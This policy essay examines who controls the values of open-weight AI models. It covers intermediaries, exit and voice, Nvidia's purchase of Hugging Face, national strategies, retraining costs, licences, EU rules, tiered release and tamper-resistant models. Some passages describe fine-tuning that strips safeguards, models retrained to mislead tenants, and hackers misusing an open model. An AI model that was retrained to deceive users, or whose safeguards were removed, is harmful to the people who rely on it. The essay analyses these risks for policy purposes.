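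Large companies already choose open models on behalf of the people who use them. According to *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, an essay from the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, in June 2026 Microsoft was considering running its Copilot Cowork agent on a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 or another open model, which would cost less. If Microsoft chose DeepSeek, office workers would be using an agent whose values came from both companies, without having chosen either. Microsoft also selects the models in Foundry Local, software that programmers use to build small models into their applications.

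An intermediary's interests may differ from its users'. For example, a company that charges by the message has a reason to make its model hard to stop talking to, and one that sells to landlords has a reason to make its model side with landlords.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the idea to AI systems and the people who rely on them. LaCroix describes three gaps in information that cause trouble, and each can also arise between a community and a company that it hires to retrain a model:

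- **Adverse selection.** Before signing a contract, the community cannot tell a competent company from an incompetent one.
- **Moral hazard.** During the work, it cannot see whether the company writes careful training examples or reuses another client's.
- **Non-verifiability.** Afterwards, members may be sure that the model gives bad advice but unable to prove it to a court.

LaCroix notes that such gaps can cause harm even when both sides want the same thing. A well-meaning company could pass on its teacher model's habits without noticing. Blind comparisons would reveal some of these failures, but not the rare ones.

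A small community may not find anyone to hire. In the plan for 5,000 people, hiring a specialist accounted for nearly all of the $4 per member. The work would take about as long for a smaller group, so a community of 50 would pay almost $400 per member. A company could spread the cost across many clients with similar beliefs, but it would then have a reason to serve large groups first. Catholics, for example, already have an assistant called Magisterium AI. AI agents could help small communities if they made the specialist's work much cheaper.

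The critics are right that hired help can fail, but people also rely on doctors and lawyers whose work they cannot fully judge. They can do so partly because professional bodies examine doctors and lawyers and can expel them. People who retrain models face no comparable examination.

### Can the chance to leave restrain a developer?

A community that distrusts an intermediary can look for another, and a user who dislikes a developer's new model can keep running the old one. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and pressing for change, for example by complaining or voting. If developers behave better because users could leave, open weights might give some power even to people who never retrain a model.

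This has happened in open-source software. In late 2014, some programmers working on Node.js, a popular tool for building websites, grew unhappy with how the company Joyent ran the project. They copied the code and started a rival called io.js. Within a year the two projects had merged under an independent foundation, and ordinary users got a better-run project without writing any code.

The developer of an open model has less to fear from a fork. Programmers could combine the improvements in io.js and Node.js, but the work outsiders put into retraining a model is hard to carry over into the developer's next release. The threat also depends on what users notice. They can tell within minutes that a model is slow, and they can look up its test scores, but few would notice if a new version supported immigration in 5% more of its answers.

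People do switch from one open model to another, as they have from Meta's models to Alibaba's Qwen. They usually switch because of ability, price or licence terms. There is no evidence that either company's values influenced this shift.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, leaving nobody to complain effectively. Similarly, the people most dissatisfied with a widely used model's values might retrain a copy and lose interest in the original, leaving the majority without the model's most determined critics. But so few people seem to retrain models for their values that neither effect is likely to be large yet.

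### Who gains and who loses

In practice, the alternative to open release is usually a closed model, whose developer is also a firm. Release looks like a failure when judged against a world in which every community sets its own model's values. The table compares open release with a closed model.

| Party | With a closed model | What changes after release |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Makes the final decision for every user, within the law | Loses control over other people's copies but still sets the defaults |
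| Other firms | Follow the developer's rules or build their own model | Can retrain the model and sell it under their own rules |
| States | Can regulate or put pressure on one company | Can build national assistants, but find it harder to control everyone else's |
| Intermediaries | Work on the developer's terms | Can choose, alter and host models for others |
| Communities | Can write prompts or ask the developer for changes | Can retrain the model, if they can pay for the work and check it |
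| Individuals | Can choose between services | Can change a small model at home, though most will use the defaults |

Communities and individuals have so little authority over a closed model's values that they can hardly lose any when its weights are released. Suppose 100 people use a closed assistant. After its developer publishes the weights, 80 keep using it unchanged, 15 use versions retrained by other companies, four use a government's version, and one retrains a copy at home. Other companies and governments now decide the model's values for 19 of the 20 people whose version changed. But all of that authority came from the original developer, and the person at home gained some too.

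The critics are right about this example in that most of the authority that moved went to firms and states. Ordinary users got a small share of the gain, as Winner would have expected, but they did not lose anything. Rawls accepted some inequalities if they left the worst-off better off than they would otherwise be, and by that standard this release is an improvement.

A small share can still matter when two parties have opposing interests. Suppose a company that manages rented flats uses a hosted model whose developer forbids threatening messages. When a comparable open model becomes available, the company retrains it to press tenants as hard as the law allows. A tenant who owes rent never had authority over the closed model, but loses the protection of the developer's rule. This is closer to what happened in Bangalore. LaCroix distinguishes the companies behind an AI system from the people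 it affects, and gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected are the least able to get the system corrected.

Citizens can also lose authority they exercise together. A parliament can order one developer to change its model, but it would struggle to enforce the same order against everyone with a copy. Voters who supported the order would then lose some of their power. In a dictatorship, the same difficulty might protect people from their government.

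The phrase "firms and states" obscures an important difference in whether voters can hold these actors accountable. If an elected government retrains a model, voters have some say in the result and can remove the government, but they have no such power over a foreign company or a dictatorship.

Supporters of release describe the gains more favourably. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote it, works for Reflection, a company that makes open models. He cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of language models through APIs, and argues that open weights let hospitals, universities, factories and small businesses adapt a model without depending on a single provider. He also advises countries to develop their own open models.

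If he is right, authority would spread well beyond three companies. But he names organisations and countries as the beneficiaries, so his case is compatible with much of what the critics say. A patient at the hospital or a worker in the factory would gain a say only if the organisation gave them one.

### What developers and hosts still control

The original developer keeps much of its influence over people who use a model unchanged, and it may also influence people who use later versions. The Atlantic Council essay describes the model on a typical laptop as the end of a chain in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a platform compresses the small model, and a vendor may fine-tune it again. Nobody keeps track of the whole process. Censorship that the first developer trained in could survive all of these steps.

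Outsiders can at least test open weights for censorship and security problems. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded DeepSeek's weights, tested them on its own servers and reported problems of both kinds. A family that installs a small version on a laptop is unlikely to run such tests.

Hosts also control which models they offer and when they withdraw them. Better home computers could reduce people's dependence on hosts. The same essay describes laptops, due in autumn 2026, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 120 billion parameters. But Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed to four bits per weight. People who want a model of that size will still need a host or an expensive server.

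### Nvidia and Hugging Face

People also have to find a model before they can use it, and many look on Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy the site for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive wrote that the site has more than 18 million users and three million models. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it.

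Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support open models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that Hugging Face's founders turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder and they wanted the platform to remain independent.

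The promises looked less secure when Huang resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern that a new chief executive might not share his support for open models. Nvidia's board announced on 23 November that it would reinstate him, but the episode showed how much people were relying on one executive's word. A later chief executive could change the policy unless regulators make the promises a condition of the sale.

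Nvidia could influence what people use without banning anything. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarises an argument by Tobias Mann of The Register, who suggests that Nvidia could gradually favour its own products through better documentation, earlier compatibility, greater visibility or subsidised computing. Commenters quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) similarly worry that models on the site could be set up to run fastest on Nvidia's chips. In February 2026, Hugging Face took on the team behind llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers, so the purchase would also give Nvidia influence over one of the main ways to avoid data centres.

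None of this directly concerns moral or political values. Nvidia makes money by selling chips and has no obvious interest in what a model tells people about abortion. But it has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Huang calls it the site's largest contributor of open models and data. If Nvidia gave its own models greater visibility, more people would use them and be exposed to whatever values their training had produced. A community's model would have little influence outside that community if few people could find it.

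Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, thinks the risk of losing developers would keep Nvidia neutral. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports his view that Hugging Face can attract more developers only if they trust it and are free to run models wherever they want, which gives Nvidia a reason to keep the site "open and neutral".

This is plausible for changes that developers would notice, such as a rule that they must use Nvidia's chips. They could move their files to another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Subtle changes to search results would be harder to detect. A publisher who left would also lose access to the millions of people who look for models on Hugging Face, which would hurt a small community more than a large company.

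The US Department of Justice is also looking into the purchase. Officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October carried by NDTV. The department has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing over the deal, and its inquiry concerns competition. A regulator could approve the purchase because rival chip makers had fair access, without considering the values of the models the site promotes.

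### Open models as carriers of national influence

The American and Chinese governments both treat open models as a way to gain influence abroad. The US government's July 2025 plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values". It says such models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan leaves developers free to decide whether to publish their weights. It also directs CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Digital Watch's *The US push for AI dominance through openness* describes it as a paradox that openness, usually associated with collaboration, is being used as a strategic weapon.

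American support for open models had grown by November 2026. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that the Trump administration told developers over the summer that it would leave open models out of its voluntary safety tests. The administration was also considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to ban Chinese open models from government work. People familiar with the matter said that President Trump and Vice-President Vance had personally intervened in the decision to reinstate Huang, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models. The White House did not comment on that connection. If the account is accurate, the government treats the leadership of a chip company as part of its policy on open weights, and it would be hard to say whether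 the resulting authority belongs to the firm or the state.

China's leaders present their open models as a service to other countries. The Atlantic Council essay reports that on 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "historic opportunity" and promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity. A day earlier, 29 countries founded the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The essay argues that China is using this organisation and its partnerships with regional bodies, including the African Union and the Arab League, to promote its models directly to governments. The Atlantic Council wants Western countries to compete harder, so it has a reason to emphasise China's success.

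Chinese law also has some effect on Chinese models. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". If a developer trains its model to comply, the weights it publishes for the rest of the world may produce the same behavior.

Other governments have good reasons to accept these models. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) explains that countries worried about their sovereignty may prefer a Chinese open model to a contract with an American provider, because it gives them more control and oversight. A ministry with its own copy can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, which gives the ministry more authority than a closed model would. Whether the country's citizens also gain depends on how much say they have over the ministry.

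A government that hopes to spread its values through open models relies on recipients not to retrain them. Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1 shows that recipients can remove unwanted behavior, such as censorship, once they know about it. They are less likely to correct behavior they haven't noticed. Czolgowski and Iyasele's comparison with survey data suggests that the developer's nationality is an unreliable guide to what to look for.

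Influence can also come from control over future models. If a ministry outside China builds a school assistant on Qwen, it can change what the assistant tells pupils about Taiwan, but it still depends on Alibaba for a better version. Alibaba had kept its most capable models closed since late 2025. Days after Xi's speech, it said it would publish the weights of a new one. Its rival Moonshot AI had also just announced an open model, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to do the same. The Chinese government may have influenced Alibaba's decision, but a ministry using Qwen would have had no part in it.

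## Lowering the threshold, and what should stay out of reach

Under the Catholic version of subsidiarity, the higher level must also help the lower one, and a developer that only publishes weights does not. The religious community of 5,000 would still need about $19,400, a specialist and many hours of its members' time. Developers and governments could make retraining cheaper, but this would also lower the cost for someone who wants a model to help attack a hospital's computers. They therefore need to decide which changes should stay difficult.

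### Who should help

A developer's duty to share is strongest for things that nobody else has, such as the base model and the examples it used in post-training. Sharing copies of these costs almost nothing, and the developer may profit from what outsiders build, as Widder and colleagues pointed out. But publishing weights is voluntary, and if it brought an expensive duty to advise everyone who asked, more developers would probably keep their weights private.

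Pius XI was thinking mainly of the state. A state can pay for help with taxes, and in a democracy voters can object if the help goes to the wrong people. So far, states that support open models have mostly helped companies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Geniac, Japan's national AI programme, helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. The model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

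A congressional report in November 2026 recommended that the United States develop its own supply of open models. The report examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the programming-tool company Anysphere use Chinese models, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Airbnb valued the "full flexibility" of open weights. The report's aim was to reduce companies' dependence on China, though a congregation might also benefit from a good American open model.

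An international body, such as the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, could help countries that cannot afford such programmes, but Homeland Security Newswire warns that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees a similar danger in China's free models and compares them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. The plan, as Sharma describes it, is to give the weights away, sell everything around them, and "own the dependency".

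Help of that kind would not satisfy subsidiarity. The help must leave the community able to retrain, test and run a model after it ends, and free to choose the model's values. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that an AI system designed to help people flourish becomes paternalistic if it contains hidden beliefs about how they should live. A government that supplied free training examples could make the same mistake, for instance by including its own view of religion in them.

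### What different kinds of help would save

The table gives estimates of what five kinds of help would save the community of 5,000. The computing offer is the one that EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, made to companies in 2025.

| Help | Saving for the community | Existing example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No money, but less of the developer's training to undo | Apertus, with 8 or 70 billion parameters | Anyone |
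| Training data and code | Varies, since the community can edit existing examples | Apertus, about 15 trillion tokens | Anyone |
| Computing time | About $1,400 | EuroHPC, 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners and up to 50,000 for others | Mainly European companies, with separate schemes for researchers |
| Preference data | Up to 250 hours of comparisons | Community Alignment, 233,319 comparisons | Anyone |
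| Evaluation tools | Up to $6,000 of a specialist's time | Petri | Anyone |

Free computing time, the most obvious form of help, would save this community only 7% of what it has to pay. It would help much more with continued pretraining. On chips comparable to the H100, EuroHPC's smaller grant would cover 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining for an 8-billion-parameter model, and its larger one would cover as many for Inkling. A congregation could probably get such a grant only through a company or a university. The congregation would also gain more from cheap public hosting than from free training, because a large model costs much more to run than to retrain.

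A base model alone might even increase the resources the community needs, because the community would have to do all of the post-training. It would be much more useful if the developer also published its post-training data. The community could keep the examples that teach mathematics and clear writing, replace those about disputes and moral questions, and run the training again. Since supervised fine-tuning seems to influence a model's values most, the fine-tuning examples may be the most useful thing a developer could release with the weights.

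Shared preference data is harder to reuse, because it records what strangers preferred. A public body could instead publish sets of answers that express clearly different values and let each community mark its own favourites. Producing such answers was the difficult part in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The body could also publish everyday dilemmas without reference answers, so that communities share the work of writing tests but judge the results by their own standards.

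These measures don't replace the specialist, who is the community's largest expense. Many governments employ advisers who visit farms, and they could employ public advisers on AI in much the same way. An adviser working 1,700 hours a year could give each of 14 communities the 120 hours that the plan requires. This would help small groups far more than free computing time would, but the adviser would need to be independent enough to help communities that the government disliked.

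### The decline in published training data

Developers are publishing less of their training data, the resource that would help most. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, those with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. Over the same period, the share going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

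These figures count downloads of every type of model, so they don't mean that 60% of developers hide their data. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or help search it, many of which researchers had trained on well-known public datasets. Companies that now compete to sell assistants have more reason to keep their data secret, so part of the decline comes from a change in the kinds of models people use.

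The decline still makes retraining harder. Without the data, a community cannot trace a model's habit, such as recommending a lawyer's letter, to its source. It has to experiment instead, which takes more of the specialist's time.

### Licences

Rules can also be a barrier to retraining a model, and cheaper computing doesn't lower it. Longpre and colleagues report that 55.1% of the 2025 downloads in their sample were of models whose licences allow open use, and 9.7% were of models with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden purposes. Another 31.2% were of models with no documented licence, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022. A cautious community might avoid these models because it can't tell whether it has permission to change them.

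Some licence restrictions apply only to large companies. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, describes the licence of Kimi K2.6, which requires a product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns over $20 million a month. This would not affect a congregation. Alderson is more concerned that developers are withholding models entirely, as Meta did with Muse Spark. DeepSeek, by contrast, has made its licences more permissive.

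Acceptable-use policies are more likely to affect small communities, as Inkling's ban on unlicensed legal advice showed. They are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. A vague ban may therefore stop a careful church committee but not an army. Developers could reduce this problem by writing narrow bans and stating plainly that recipients may change a model's moral and political outlook.

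### The European rule on computing power

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and to have a copyright policy. These duties would be a heavy burden for a community that had retrained someone else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, however, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

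If the person trains the same number of active parameters, N, as the original developer did, the formula for computing power gives

(6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D

where d is the number of tokens in the modification and D is the number in the original training. The person becomes a provider if d is more than a third of D. For Inkling, which learned from 45 trillion tokens, that means more than 15 trillion.

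Almost nobody who starts from a published model would become a provider under this rule. The threshold is 750,000 times larger than the 20-million-token run that might change Inkling's values, and 150 times larger than continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens. Each pass through the Basque text used to train Latxa came to about 0.2% of Llama 2's training.

If a community doesn't know how much computing power went into the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original belongs to the most powerful class, which the Act regards as posing systemic risk. The light run on an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 35,000 times less computing than the lower threshold. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification. However, the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.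 The Act's separate rules on applications, such as software that screens job applicants, apply however little computing the retraining took.

The Commission's threshold is a sensible way to spare small communities paperwork, but it offers little protection against dangerous changes because it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A property company could use 20 million tokens to make a model mislead tenants about their rights without becoming a provider, while someone who trained the model on 16 trillion tokens of harmless poetry would become one. A rule based on effect would be fairer, but somebody would have to test each derived model, and small communities would be least able to pay for that.

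### Harm that crosses borders

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer cannot correct a fault in a downloaded copy of a model, and that the developer's safety tests cover only the version it released. The test results may no longer apply after others have fine-tuned that version, combined it with another model or given it tools. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the damage that well-meaning fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards.

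For most disagreements about values, supporters of release want this loss of control. A developer shouldn't be able to "correct" the community's preference for reconciliation. If the model gives a member bad advice, most of the harm falls on people who had some say in how the community trained it.

A model that helps criminals break into computer networks is different because its victims may live anywhere. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Those organisations had no part in the decision to publish the model. No village or congregation could have protected them, so even under subsidiarity the problem belongs to a higher level of authority.

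That reasoning supports limits on dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons or attacking hospitals, but not government control over what models say about religion or immigration. SiliconANGLE reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction when he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His company sells closed models, but many supporters of open release could accept the principle.

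Governments can interpret danger broadly. *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (The News, 2026) reports that 21 Asia-Pacific economies endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" in July 2026. The United States and China could both endorse this because the phrase can mean very different things. A government might decide that a model's views on Taiwan threaten its security. A higher authority that wants to limit retraining should therefore have to name the harm, show that it crosses borders and explain why lower authorities cannot prevent it.

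### Tiered release

Several proposals would allow developers to publish some models and restrict others. Toh and Jain describe three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** consists of models with deliberately limited abilities. Developers can publish their weights, and people may use them anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** serves research and business. Some weights are open, while access to more capable models requires registration and may involve monitoring.
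- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems. The public cannot download these weights, and only vetted organisations get access.

Toh and Jain would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system would get the highest tier that any of these indicates. They want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to make the assessment, because developers who classify their own models face no outside check.

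If the religious community used a small model to answer members' questions, the model would fit the first tier or the lower part of the second. If the community then let it send letters and manage accounts for long periods without approval, it would reach level 3 on Toh and Jain's autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 4. This level of autonomy pushes a system towards the top tier even if its abilities are modest. But anyone who holds the weights can add the software that makes a model autonomous, so a regulator would have to choose a tier for the weights before knowing what people would build with them.

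Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on evidence that a model is safe. They note that no common standard exists, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an essay from their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, compares restricted access for high-stakes uses to the rules for medical databases, which let researchers see sensitive records under certain conditions.

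China has considered tiers too. ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) describes a proposal from a May roundtable, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, to bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them inside the country. Ding and Anderson report that in October the Chinese government published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models abroad. The ban on attack tools targets a recognisable danger, but restricting a model for being better than its rivals looks more like protecting a national advantage.

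Any tiered system would limit how far authority over values can spread. Communities could have full authority over weaker models, while the developers of the strongest models would keep the final decision unless they signed binding contracts or transferred weights privately. This limit might be acceptable if it prevented serious harm, but the tiers would have to move as technology improved. If today's frontier remained the limit for ten years, communities could not retrain models that had become ordinary.

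### What a ban would involve

In *Where the Weight Lies*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 4 November 2026, Meyers, Sharma and Jennifer Tridgell ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. All three questions matter to anyone who hopes to retrain a model.

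A government could forbid developers to publish weights, or forbid people to use models from certain countries. Just Security describes a bill by the American senator Josh Hawley that would prohibit imports of any AI model from China, including open ones, as well as exports to China. No general ban had followed by mid-October 2026. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States was relying on narrower measures, including bans on government purchases.

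Derived models would make a ban based on origin hard to define. In *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. Most new models in Lambert and Brand's count start from Qwen, a Chinese model family. A ban on everything derived from Chinese weights might cost an American congregation a model it had spent months retraining, while a ban that exempted derived models would exclude much of what Americans use.

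Enforcement would also be uneven, because a government can reach hosts and developers much more easily than private copies. Uren reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter in August 2026. Those records omit everyone who runs a model privately, and a regulator would also struggle to see them. People who obey the law or depend on a host, including most small communities, would lose the most. The Atlantic Council would rather governments punish harmful conduct than ban models, but punishment comes too late to prevent some of the worst harms.

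American courts might also object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A community that trains a model to express its beliefs would have a particular interest in these protections, and would also need to be able to read the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

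The effect on sovereignty depends on who imposes the ban. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* quotes President Macron's warning, after the suspension of Claude Fable 5, about the damage if the United States could suddenly "turn off the switch". Open weights protect other countries from that, but a Chinese ban on publishing them would also cut those countries off from future models. In July 2026, ASPI judged that Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all current open-weight language models, although Inkling appeared in the United States a few days later. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has since unveiled its latest flagship Qwen without releasing the weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Countries such as Japan and Singapore, whose national programmes build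 on Chinese models, have little influence over that decision.

### Making published models harder to retrain

A developer might not have to choose between publishing and withholding a model if it could publish one that resisted dangerous changes. Researchers have tried to build such models in two main ways.

The first is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with about seven billion parameters. It was much harder to teach these models the missing knowledge than to teach it to models given safeguards after pretraining, and the filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity may explain this, since a model can't return to knowledge that its pretraining never included. Chinese developers may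 be taking a similar approach. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyberattack abilities of Hy4 before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The second approach changes the weights so that later training on a dangerous subject has little effect. This would be useful for models that have already learned the subject, but it is harder to do selectively because the same weights contribute to many abilities.

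Both methods could in principle work without interfering with value retraining. A model does not need to know how to make a pathogen to recommend reconciliation, and removing that knowledge doesn't commit it to a view on abortion. Some useful knowledge overlaps with dangerous knowledge. A hospital may need a model that understands infectious disease, and defenders need to understand attacks, as Hugging Face's staff did after the break-in. Vetted institutions could receive a more capable version under the kind of access Toh and Jain propose, while everyone else used the restricted one.

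Harmful dispositions are a harder problem than dangerous knowledge, because a model needs no secret information to manipulate lonely people into spending money. To prevent someone from training a model to do this, a developer would have to make part of its character permanent, such as honesty or concern for the user. Many people would welcome that, but a developer that could make honesty permanent could probably do the same with the model's view of immigration or its silence about Taiwan. The community would then have the weights but be unable to change the values that mattered to it, and it might not discover this until several attempts at retraining had failed.

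Developers should therefore disclose what they have locked, and a public authority should keep the list of permitted locks short. Testers should check that each lock keeps the dangerous ability weak after further training, which is already one of Toh and Jain's criteria. They should also retrain the protected model and an unprotected copy towards several ordinary sets of values, and compare how well each learned them. If the protected model could no longer learn to suggest talking to a neighbour before calling a lawyer, the lock would be too broad.
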